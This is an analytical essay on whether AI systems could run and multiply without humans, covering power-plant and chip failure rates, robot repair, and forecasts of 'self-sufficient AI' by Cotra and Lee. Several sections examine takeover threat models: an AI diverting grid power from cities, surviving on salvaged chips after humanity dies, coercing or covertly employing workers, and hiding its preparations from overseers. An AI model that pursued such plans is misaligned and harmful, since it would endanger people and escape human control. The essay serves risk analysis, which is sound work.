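If nobody could make new chips, AI systems could still run on the millions of existing accelerators. But those accelerators would need constant electricity and cooling, and eventually repairs. Suppose that everyone who runs or repairs power stations, grids and data centres disappears overnight and nobody replaces them. They leave the equipment running, and the AI systems can still send commands over the network but have no robots.

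### What would stop first

Many power stations would stop within days for lack of fuel. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that coal supplied about 30% of data centres' electricity, gas about 26%, nuclear power 15%, and renewable sources most of the rest.

The table gives rough estimates of how long each type of plant could run unattended. The estimates are based on how the plants work, because no country has tested them by leaving its power stations unstaffed.

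| Plant | What would end the run | Unattended running time |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Bunkers by the boiler hold a day's coal or less, and people move the rest from the yard | About a day |
| Gas | Little or no fuel on site, and pipelines need working compressors | Hours to days |
| Nuclear | Fuel lasts 18 to 24 months, but the reactor shuts itself down after a fault or a grid failure | Days to weeks, perhaps months |
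| Hydroelectric | Debris at the water intake, worn bearings, control faults | Weeks to months, perhaps longer |
| Solar with batteries | Inverters and batteries wear out after 10 to 15 years, panels after 25 or more | Years, if it can run without the grid |

A coal plant may have two months' supply in its yard, but it needs people to drive the bulldozers that move the coal. Hydroelectric plants would run longer because water flows to them without human work, and companies already operate many of them by remote control.

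A grid failure could shut down power plants that still had fuel. Electricity supply has to match demand every second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches, while people plan for larger ones by starting and stopping power stations. As coal and gas plants shut down, the remaining generators would slow under the extra load. Protective switches would then cut power to whole districts, and if that wasn't enough, the generators would disconnect automatically to avoid damage. Some people discussing this scenario online expect the grid to collapse within days, which seems right for a grid that nobody is managing.

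An AI system with access to the control software could keep a data centre running for longer by cutting off cities and factories and keeping one hydroelectric station connected to it. However, data centres are hard for a small grid to supply because their power consumption can change suddenly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained a large language model, describes tens of thousands of accelerators pausing or restarting together. The site's consumption could change by tens of megawatts in an instant, which strained even an ordinary grid. The AI system would have to change its workload gradually or risk tripping its only generator.

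A nuclear plant would be a worse power source for an AI system running without people. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so the cooling pumps need electricity from the grid or from diesel generators, which typically have enough diesel for about a week. A longer grid outage might damage the reactor beyond repair.

Data centres have limited backup power. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators often have enough fuel for a day or two. Cooling has to keep working throughout. Suppose a rack produces 120 kilowatts of heat and its share of the cooling loop contains 500 litres of water. If the chillers stop while the pumps keep running, the water warms by about 3.4 °C a minute, or 20 °C in six minutes, and the processors would soon have to slow down or switch off. Many sites also depend on the local waterworks because they cool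 by evaporation.

Servers would stop occasionally even if power and cooling kept working. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a computer with 1,168 accelerators at the University of Illinois. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, about one every three and a half months. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Staff had to restart the system. An AI system could send the restart commands only if a copy of it was running on another machine.

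### Sites with their own power

The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts and 1.5% of the world's consumption. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts.

Supplying that much power also takes transmission lines, cables and transformers. The IEA reported that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and a burned-out one would be hard to replace even with factories and heavy-lift crews. Without them, the data centre it supplied would probably stay without power unless it had another connection.

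Some data centres generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection. This would protect them from a grid collapse, but on-site gas turbines still need a pipeline, and a reactor next door still needs operators. Only a site with its own hydroelectric, solar or similar supply could run without fuel deliveries.

A one-gigawatt data centre running on solar power would need four gigawatts of panels if they produce a quarter of their rated power on average. That is 10 million panels of 400 watts each, covering about 80 square kilometres at two hectares per megawatt. The site would also need 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through 16 hours of weak or no sunlight. The AI system could manage with far fewer batteries if it ran only during the day, since a model stored on disk stays intact when the power is off.

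This makes solar power the best option for a site without people, but it still needs maintenance. Storms break panels, dust covers them, and a failed inverter disconnects a whole group of them. A large solar site would lose capacity gradually as parts failed, whereas a gas-powered site would stop all at once.

### How often accelerators fail

The best-known failure figures come from the training of Llama 3 in 2024. Meta used up to 16,384 accelerators, and training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of the stoppages. Compute Law Blog reports 148 failures of the accelerators and 72 of their memory, and puts the annual failure rate at about 9%. This is correct, since 220 failures among 16,384 accelerators is 1.34% in 54 days, or 9.1% a year.

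Newer figures are mixed. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job with about 32,000 accelerators, which had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 job had about 3.8, assuming eight accelerators per server, so Meta's hardware or its handling of faults seems to have improved. But Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 accelerators. That is equivalent to 22% a year, though the rate is very uncertain because it is based on so few failures.

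Failures disrupt training much more than they would threaten an AI system's survival. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job using 100,000 accelerators would have a failure every 18 minutes. If every machine had to stop for ten minutes each time, the job would make progress only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by letting unaffected groups of machines carry on. A trained model could run as separate copies on separate groups of servers, so one failure would stop only one copy.

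These failure rates also include many faults that don't destroy anything. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In another study, with 256 accelerators, restarting fixed 73%. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures were of types that usually need only an automatic correction, a reset or a reboot. Software can do all of these, so a well-run system would probably lose fewer than 9% of its chips a year.

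Other evidence is less encouraging. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many failures required repair by the vendor. Newer chips may also be less reliable. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), memory errors occur 3.2 times as often on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100. *Leto* suggests this may be because the H100 has more memory.

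None of these clusters has run long enough to show what happens after five or ten years. The best long-term evidence is from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 accelerators from its first batch. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had one of the two main types of failure. Many of the failures came after about three and a half years. Both types were typical signs of a faulty resistor on the circuit board, so a single bad component can shorten the life of a whole generation of hardware.

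Cooling seems to matter a lot. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and *SSH-Net* (2026) finds that accelerators at the top were less likely to survive than those at the bottom. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the blogger Goedecke reads the data as showing that more than 95% of accelerators in the bottom section survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on position.

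Goedecke disputes a claim, reported by Tom's Hardware, that heavily used accelerators last one to three years. He traces it to an anonymous Google employee, probably speaking in a paid interview, whose identity Tom's Hardware couldn't verify. By contrast, Fortune (2025) mentions eight-year-old Google accelerators in full use, and Amazon's cloud business claimed in 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. Both companies have reasons to make their hardware sound durable, but these reports are still much stronger evidence than an anonymous guess.

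Companies also retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a limited power supply may earn more by using its electricity to run newer, more efficient chips. An AI system with no new chips to buy would not have this reason to discard old ones.

### How fast a stock of chips would shrink

If each chip has the same chance of failing every year, and nobody replaces it, the number left after *t* years is

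*N* = *N*₀ × *e*^(−*rt*)

where *N*₀ is the starting number and *r* is the annual failure rate. Half are gone after 0.69/*r* years. At 9% a year that takes about 7.7 years, provided power and cooling hold. The table applies the formula to the records above, treating every recorded failure as permanent.

| Record | Failures per year | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, bottom section, first three years | under 2% | over 40 years |
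| Llama 3, accelerators and memory | 9% | 7.7 years |
| Lablup's B200 accelerators | 22% | 3.1 years |
| IBM, at 2% a month | 24% | 2.9 years |
| IBM, at 5% a month | 60% | 1.2 years |

The Titan row is too optimistic because chips and circuit boards wear out, and Titan's failure rate rose later. The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic because resets would restore some of the hardware.

The loss would be much faster if one bad accelerator disabled a whole server. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Google diagnoses faulty machines, says that a machine stops working when a component fails. At an annual failure rate of 9% per accelerator, a server with eight of them would average 0.72 failures a year. Half the servers would be down in just under 12 months, even though most of their accelerators still worked. A robot that could move working accelerators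 out of broken servers would extend this time back towards 7.7 years. Software might recover some of that time by turning off the faulty accelerator and using the other seven, if the fault allowed it.

Pumps, fans, power supplies and disks also fail. Network switches are fairly reliable, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports a critical error rate of only 0.051% a month for those at the Chinese company Alibaba, but each switch serves many machines. The AI system could salvage spares for all of these parts if something could install them.

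### Who would do the repairs?

AI already does much of the diagnosis of faulty machines, but technicians still carry out the repairs. Google's system had run for six months in more than 50 clusters when Wen and colleagues described it. After hours of automatic tests, the AI picks out the faulty parts from the more than 100 replaceable ones in a machine and recommends a repair. A technician makes the repair, and the tests run again. If the machine still fails after several attempts, expert technicians take over. The system cut downtime by 18% on machines with ordinary accelerators and 16% on those with Google's own chips.

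Many of the repairs are simple. Wen and colleagues say that often someone only has to unplug a part and plug it back in. A robot might learn to do this fairly easily, though it would have to reach a small connector among the cables without pulling out anything else.

Software can also hide how much repair work is waiting. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 accelerators in which full automation cut the average time to restore capacity after a machine failure from about 56 hours to 5. But that figure assumes that a replacement is always ready. Repair times for the broken machines depended mainly on an outside service company's schedule. Software can keep a job running only while there are spare healthy machines to move it to. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems like Delta would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with failures, assuming staff keep returning machines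 to service.

The share of faults that software could fix is hard to estimate. In a ByteDance cluster described in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026), 46% of maintenance tickets concerned software, 41% hardware and 13% the building or its environment. Some of the hardware tickets may have needed only a reset, but software can't repair physical faults such as a leaking pipe.

Most servers in a Microsoft experiment ran for about two years without anyone touching them. In 2018 the company sank 855 servers off the Orkney Islands in a sealed container filled with dry nitrogen. Six failed, compared with eight out of 135 in a matching group on land, so the failure rate was about an eighth as high. The nitrogen probably reduced corrosion, and nobody bumped into the equipment. But these were ordinary servers, much less dense than AI racks, and they drew power from a cable that people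 maintained on shore.

Designers of data centres in orbit have to plan from the start for having no technicians on board. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a one-megawatt station with no crew. Robots would do the repairs. The station would carry six months of spares, keep a tenth of its capacity in reserve, and have cooling loops that can be shut off one at a time. The proposal's list of technologies still to be developed includes robots that can rescue other robots. Even with such robots, supply ships would restock the station, and a gigawatt-scale version would need technical staff.

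Grid maintenance is harder to automate because the equipment is spread over whole countries. Four-legged robots already carry out inspections, but finding a fallen line is much easier than putting it back up. A repair robot would have to reach the site, clear a tree, replace a pole and tension the cable, perhaps during the storm that caused the damage. A small site with its own solar panels would avoid nearly all of this work.

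### Could salvage buy decades?

AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the many parts that keep breaking. AI Impacts estimates that accelerators last about five to seven years, after which the system would need new ones from a supply chain with no workers left. The system could try to learn the necessary skills beforehand, but people might notice it practising how to run a power grid.

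One reader replied that the argument overstates the difficulties because it doesn't consider how an AI system would try to solve them. Others have since worked out a more detailed answer, in which one very capable AI system starts with a single chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scrap. The first robots wouldn't need excellent hands, since students have built crude ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. Solar panels can last 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. The AI could use that time to slowly learn to make new chips.

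Sceptics expected an AI running without people to fail within weeks or months because the power stations would stop. One changed his mind when he realised that the imagined AI had its own solar panels, and agreed that it could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether the AI depended on the grid.

The rest depends largely on how much compute the AI needs. Suppose it can salvage a million accelerators, which fail at 9% a year. If it needs 500,000 of them, it runs short in 7.7 years. If it needs 100,000, it has almost 26 years, and if it needs 1,000, about 77. The optimists assume one chip can run an AI system at the level of a brilliant person. The sceptic expected the first systems capable of a takeover to need far more.

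Today's models fall in between. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with 2 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would fill the memory of 11 B200 accelerators, which would draw about 20 kilowatts based on the power consumption of Nvidia's racks. Supplying that would take roughly 250 solar panels rated at 400 watts, if they average 20% of that output. An AI system could salvage that many from the roofs of a few streets, but one copy of today's best model couldn't rebuild an industry. Home computers would add more chips, and Fortune describes proposals to link idle graphics chips in homes and offices into one network. However, ordinary internet connections would fail with the grid, and such networks can be slower than a data centre anyway.

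The number of robots matters almost as much. Suppose each robot breaks down once every 1,000 hours on average, and another robot takes 24 hours to fix it. With two robots, it takes about 2.4 years on average before both are broken at once and neither can be repaired. With three, it takes about 66 years. This assumes that the robots have plenty of spare parts, can fix any fault and fail independently. A flood or a bad software update could disable all three at once, so a cautious AI system would keep some of them elsewhere.

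Opinions differ even about much larger fleets of robots. One participant in these discussions doubted that he could survive for more than a few years as a program in an empty world, even if he controlled 10,000 robots. Another asked why so many robots would all break beyond repair on a planet full of parts. The sceptic who accepted the solar-powered case thought that in most other cases robot production would take at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover, because the AI would have little compute and few easily reached resources. He gave no calculation for these figures. The AI could wait a long time if robots can repair one another with salvaged parts, but if each repair needs a new precision gearbox, it might run out of robots long before it ran out of chips.

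The salvage argument also requires that, when the grid fails, at least one copy of the AI already has an independent power supply and a robot it can control without the public network. Household solar systems commonly shut off during a blackout for safety, so a robot might first have to rewire one, perhaps using car batteries. An electrician could do this fairly easily, but if no robot could do it before the backup generators ran out of fuel, the AI would be unable to use the millions of chips and panels left in the world.

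## Self-sufficient AI: definitions and forecasts

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AI *self-sufficient* if, were every human to die suddenly, the AI systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" with the physical infrastructure they already had. AI systems that outlasted humanity by decades on salvaged chips and solar panels would not qualify if they were dying out. Cotra wanted a more concrete milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term she tries to avoid because people keep weakening its definition.

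### What the definition requires

The definition applies to AI systems together with their chips, factories, power stations and robots, so a model alone cannot meet it, however capable it is.

The test assumes that everyone dies without warning, so the AI systems can't take over jobs beforehand or call anyone for help. They start with the machines that exist that day but can learn and improvise afterwards. If an AI with two robots and a solar panel could rebuild the chip industry, it would pass, even if people had been running every fab until then. Cotra seems to allow for this, because she says AI systems without enough robots to maintain the grid might find a creative solution. AI could therefore become self-sufficient either by taking over a working stack or by being able to rebuild one before its hardware failed.

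The AI systems also have to multiply, so a site that could replace every broken server but never add a new one would survive but not count as self-sufficient.

"Indefinitely" means until the AI systems reach hard physical limits. Cotra expects that to involve colonising space, but readers who think this is impossible can take the limit to be the largest AI population the Earth could support. Along the way, the AI systems would have to find new sources of power and materials as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids. She concludes that they would eventually need science and technology far beyond what people have now. It is uncertain whether human civilisation would meet this standard. Her forecast uses a somewhat milder version, in which AI systems could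 probably continue "for centuries" after a plague.

AGI is a different milestone from self-sufficient AI because most definitions of AGI cover only what AI can do. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, already met this definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the argument was very interesting. A system could meet most definitions of AGI while people still mined all the quartz and repaired all the power lines.

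Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a definition of AGI that is closer to Cotra's idea. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he would call an AI system AGI if it could continue civilisation by itself after being uploaded into a robot body and all humans disappearing. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* reports nearly the same wording. Buterin admits that this would be very hard to measure. His test provides the robot body, so it measures only the AI's abilities, while Cotra's also depends on what people have built and which jobs they have handed over.

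Cotra considers this an advantage. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry has few consumer regulations to satisfy, its managers like new technology, and AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over that part of the business itself. This argument is convincing for chip design, but less so for the thousands of small firms that make valves and bearings, since an AI company can't easily take over all of them.

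Nobody can run the test for self-sufficiency. Cotra expects a period when robots do most of the work but people still do odd jobs throughout production, and it isn't clear how hard those people would be to replace.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post in Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence, divides the path to full automation using three thresholds that can apply to any sector of the economy.

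- *Adequacy*: machines could produce something without people, even if very little.
- *Parity*: losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people would increase output.

No major sector has reached adequacy. In farming, for example, output would fall by 100% if nobody could do any work, because the tractors and harvesters would stand still. If farmers lost their machines instead, Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. Chess is beyond supremacy, since a human teammate can only slow the computer down.

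To apply the thresholds to AI production, suppose that the world has 30 million accelerators and 9% of them fail each year. The AI stack must then make 2.7 million a year to keep the total steady. The table gives invented figures for how many million the stack could make each year in the long run.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI without people | People without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 10 | 0 | 8 |
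| Adequacy | 12 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Self-sufficiency | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity | 30 | 9 | 8 |
| Supremacy | 50 | 55 | 8 |

At adequacy, the machines make half a million accelerators a year, so the stock shrinks towards about 5.6 million, where failures match production. At self-sufficiency, they make 4 million a year, enough to replace failures and add 1.3 million to the stock. Self-sufficiency also requires them to build new fabs, because otherwise the stock would level off at about 44 million.

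Self-sufficiency should come no later than parity. At parity, machines alone make more than people could make without AI, and people without AI built and expanded the chip industry. This argument holds only for long-run output, because in the first year after everyone died, the factories might still be using up spare parts that no machine could make.

People are also far from useless at parity. In the table, removing them at that stage still cuts output by 70%. Cotra's January definition of "full automation" of AI research was much stricter. It required the leading company's progress to slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff, a threshold she called arbitrary.

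It would be hard to notice when a sector reached adequacy. For example, if a fab could make a few chips without staff, its owner would have no reason to test this by running it without them. Cotra thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, although she expected that AI agents left alone would get stuck within weeks.

Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. At parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expects the AI systems they develop to learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. Automating AI production would then mainly require companies to install AI in enough places and build enough actuators. Those two tasks make up most of the work that Lee expects to take decades.

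*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, reports Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Greenblatt defines parity slightly differently from Cotra, as the point when a sector would do better to fire all its people than to go back to the AI of 2020.

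The two medians are about two and a half years apart, but Cotra doesn't necessarily expect a gap of that length. Greenblatt explains that each step has a small chance of taking a very long time, and together these chances push the later median further out. For two other milestones, his medians are 3.5 years apart, yet he thinks the gap will most likely be around 1.75 years if the first milestone arrives before 2035.

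### How many people does the AI stack need?

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks a weaker one may matter more for policy. It would be based on how many people AI systems still need and what skills those people must have. In her debate with Lee, she guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, though nobody seems to have counted. She would like somebody to map the whole stack and work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. The people still needed would include the farmers who feed chip workers as well as the chip workers.

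Skills matter because 10,000 people who can do ordinary manual work are much easier to find than 10,000 lithography engineers. Cotra imagines workers with no special training wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI system tells them what to do. Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts people would put up with it.

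Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people could be enough. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs are spread around the world. In his example of a Chilean mine, somebody has to be there to do the last 1% of the work.

Suppose the stack needs 30 million full-time workers today. If machines took over 99% of their hours, the remaining work would still take 300,000 people. Reducing that number to 3,000 would require machines to do 99.99% of the work, or 99.999% if the stack had grown tenfold.

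The distance between sites makes it even harder. At 4.2 people per round-the-clock position, 3,000 people could fill about 714 positions. That is enough for about two at each of the 350 factories that Nvidia says contribute to its Vera Rubin systems, with nobody left for the mines, the power stations or the factories that make the tools.

These numbers support Cotra's view more if the work can wait. If each site needed a visit only one day a week, and the sites were close together, 3,000 people working five days a week could look after 15,000 of them. Whether thousands of people would be enough therefore depends on how long each site can run unattended, as well as on how much of the work the machines do. If robots can do only 99% of each job, Lee is almost certainly right. But the number of people needed could fall quickly if robots improved, because each extra nine in that percentage cuts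 it by a factor of ten.

Lee also argues against very small numbers. If a thousand humanlike bodies were enough, he says, AI systems wouldn't need people at all, because they could use bad robots and repair or replace them every week. Cotra replies that her thousands of people would work alongside millions of robots. Even so, very expensive robots would be worth using for a job that takes only a few thousand bodies, so the last few thousand people might not be needed for long unless they did things no robot could do at any price.

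### The forecasts side by side

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and could do so within five. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20. He also sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens, which leaves roughly 30–40% for a date more than 50 years away.

Cotra also gave a 2.5% chance that AI would be self-sufficient by the end of 2026. The table includes this forecast and the two for parity.

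| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | 2.5% by the end of 2026 |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never |
| Cotra, as reported by Redwood Research | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in the AI stack and in war | Median late 2034 |

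Cotra's forecasts aren't fully consistent. In the debate, she gives a 50% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years, or by about 2036. But if self-sufficiency comes no later than parity, her mid-2032 median for parity implies a median for self-sufficiency of mid-2032 or earlier. She may have changed her mind between the two forecasts, or she may count as parity some situations that wouldn't last without people.

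Greenblatt's date is later partly because his milestone is harder. It requires AI to reach parity in everything relevant to winning a war, as well as in mining, construction and manufacturing. He says his numbers aren't stable and that he changed them noticeably within a week. His rough agreement with Cotra is also limited evidence, since he borrowed her framework and both expect automated AI research to speed everything up.

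Two other published timelines describe related events but do not forecast self-sufficiency. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo discusses with 80,000 Hours, AGI arrives by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, household robots become about as reliable and widespread between 2028 and 2030 as Waymo's taxis were in 2025. By Lee's reasoning, household robots at that stage would still face years of slow expansion.

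Cotra has published a check of her December 2024 forecasts for AI in 2025. She overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated leading AI companies' annualised revenue, which reached about $30.5 billion rather than the roughly $17 billion she predicted. These errors don't show a consistent bias, and the accuracy of one-year forecasts is a poor guide to the accuracy of ten-year ones.

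### Why they disagree

Lee's minimum of 20 years roughly follows from two of his other estimates. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, and he estimates another 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to at least 100 million robots. Even if the prototype arrived in ten years, the total would be 20 to 30 years. His median of 50 years allows for the prototype to come much later, or for the robots to keep breaking.

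Cotra asks Lee whether he would extrapolate a steady trend in which the number of good robots doubles every year. Lee says costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he doesn't think anyone can predict repairs the same way. If production doubled every year from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, the total made would pass five million in 2033 and 100 million in 2037. So it makes little difference whether AI needs Cotra's "millions" of robots or Lee's 100 million. A 20-fold increase takes only four or five years of doubling, while their median forecasts are 40 years apart.

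Most of the gap must therefore come from when useful robots arrive and whether they ever do the last few tasks. Cotra attributes the failings of today's humanoids mainly to their AI, while Lee also blames the hardware. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of a job, hire somebody for the rest, and then expand the whole arrangement. Such a company can grow very large while still employing workers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work too.

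They also disagree about how much extra intelligence would help. Cotra's forecast assumes big increases in intelligence, and her 2.5% for 2026 reflects how much she thinks it could achieve with existing hardware. In the same set of forecasts, she gave a 5% chance of AI that beats the world's best expert in every field, which she saw as the main route to self-sufficiency that year. If it were the only route, her figures would imply that such an AI had about an even chance of becoming self-sufficient within months. It would have to redesign industrial production and run it with about 10,000 humanoids or whatever other actuators it could adapt. An even chance seems very optimistic given the difficulties with gearboxes, crystal growing and chip yields.

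Superintelligent AI might also skip humanoids. Cotra imagines it directing people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She doesn't think anyone can give this route a very low probability. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. A robot with fingers that heal might likewise require a completely different technology.

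In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a similar disagreement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that some AI systems have to learn from failures in the real world, which takes time, and that customers may not want to be the test subjects. Customers' reluctance should be less of a problem in a chip company's own factory, where the company can accept the risk. The delay would remain, because if an elbow motor wears out after two years, engineers need two years to find that out unless they can find a reliable way to speed up the test.

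### What would change their minds

Collier asked both of them what they would watch for over the next two or three years. The table combines their answers. "Earlier" means that they would expect self-sufficient AI sooner.

| Observation | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid production grows rapidly | Earlier | Earlier, even if the robots aren't very good |
| Robot hands steadily improve | Earlier | Earlier |
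| Humanoids become much cheaper and easier to repair | – | Earlier |
| AI for controlling robots stops improving | Later | – |
| Specialised machines take over more of the stack, but companies build few humanoids | Roughly on track | People remain essential |
| Automation of the stack stalls | Later | – |

Cotra also wants to know why nobody has built a really good robot hand. If a company could build one for $100 million but has no reason to, hands are a smaller obstacle than if nobody knows how. Lee considers good hands less important than his other arguments suggest. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, although people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

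The most informative outcome would be for specialised machines to spread without humanoids, because Cotra and Lee would interpret it differently. Cotra would count every job that a machine took over, whatever the machine looked like. Lee would see bolted-down robots and driverless lorries that still needed people to load, unload and repair them. The number of people still needed would help settle the disagreement. If specialised machines cut it from tens of millions to tens of thousands, Lee would have underestimated them, but if it stayed in the millions while output soared, he would have been right.

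So far, the evidence has shifted somewhat towards Cotra's view. Humanoid production has grown rapidly, and GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that AI for controlling robots hasn't stagnated. But Denain and Rivière found that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, so the growth in production is weak evidence that the robots can replace workers. Neither he nor Cotra knows how many hours these robots work before they need repair, which is probably the figure they would learn most from.

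## Does needing people make AI less dangerous to them?

If AI systems would break down without people, they seem to have a good reason not to harm them. The argument has three steps:

1. AI systems need human labour to keep running.
2. A system with long-term goals would know this, and would have to keep running to achieve them.
3. It would therefore not destroy or overpower people until it could replace them.

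AI Impacts defends part of this argument against the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts answers that both sides can lose, because the AI would stop running soon after the power stations shut down.

The first step is clearly true today. The third step combines two claims that need to be separated, because an AI system that needs workers has a reason not to kill them but may have no reason not to rule them.

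### Whose labour, and on whose terms?

Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Thirty million would be less than 0.4% of the 8 billion people alive. An AI system could depend completely on those workers and still have no practical use for the other 99.6%.

The protection covers more people than this number suggests because, as Lee points out, those workers live all over the world. A nuclear war or an epidemic would kill workers the AI needs along with people it doesn't. Dependence therefore deters indiscriminate killing more than it deters killing only people whose work the AI doesn't need.

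Needing people's work also doesn't mean needing their consent. In ancient Sparta, a subject people called the helots grew the citizens' food. They greatly outnumbered the citizens, and a successful revolt would have ruined Sparta, so the Spartans used terror to control them. According to the historian Thucydides, the Spartans once offered freedom to the helots who had served best in war, picked out about 2,000, and secretly killed them. Sparta could do this and still have enough helots to grow its food.

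Forced workers have sometimes won their freedom. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, enslaved people made up almost 90% of the population. They rebelled in 1791, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. But many of Sparta's helots had to wait some three centuries, until a foreign army invaded and freed them. Their masters' dependence on them gave both groups potential power, but they could use it only when they could organise and survive the reprisals.

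AI Impacts thinks it would be much harder for an AI system to enslave or persuade the people it needed than to win over a small, hand-picked group, since the relevant workers live all over the world and probably have very different politics. That is a serious obstacle for an AI system that has already wrecked the economy. But if the economy is still working, the AI doesn't have to persuade most of them of anything. A quartz miner in North Carolina works for a wage and doesn't know whose software will run on the silicon. An AI system with money could buy chips and electricity through companies that didn't know who the customer was.

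Workers also have less bargaining power if they are easy to replace. A fab would have trouble if a lithography engineer refused to work, but by the next morning it could replace someone who only follows instructions through an earpiece. In Cotra's scenario, where AI directs unskilled workers, people would therefore lose bargaining power before robots replaced anyone. Luisa Rodriguez reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly thinks superintelligent AI might coach unskilled people through construction work by phone as a step towards an economy run by robots. Despite Lee's doubts, people might readily accept such work if it paid well and was offered as an ordinary job.

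### When dependence would not deter

The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. A system whose only goal is to finish a task this week gains nothing from a power grid that works next year. AI Impacts accepts this but points out that such a system would also have less reason to kill anyone. The usual fear is that an AI with almost any long-term goal would try to control as many resources as possible, and a short-term goal gives it less reason to do so. This is a fair answer to the fear of deliberate conquest, but it is less reassuring about damage that a system might do as a side effect of its task.

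Some people knowingly destroy themselves along with others, so AI Impacts doesn't rule out an AI doing the same. It calls an attack by an unprepared AI a potential murder-suicide.

A system that wanted to survive could also misjudge whether it would. AI Impacts argues that an AI that attacked before testing whether it could run its whole supply chain would be staking its survival on skills it had never used. Practising first might expose it, because people would find it much easier to notice an AI making its own chips than to tell whether it was lying about its goals.

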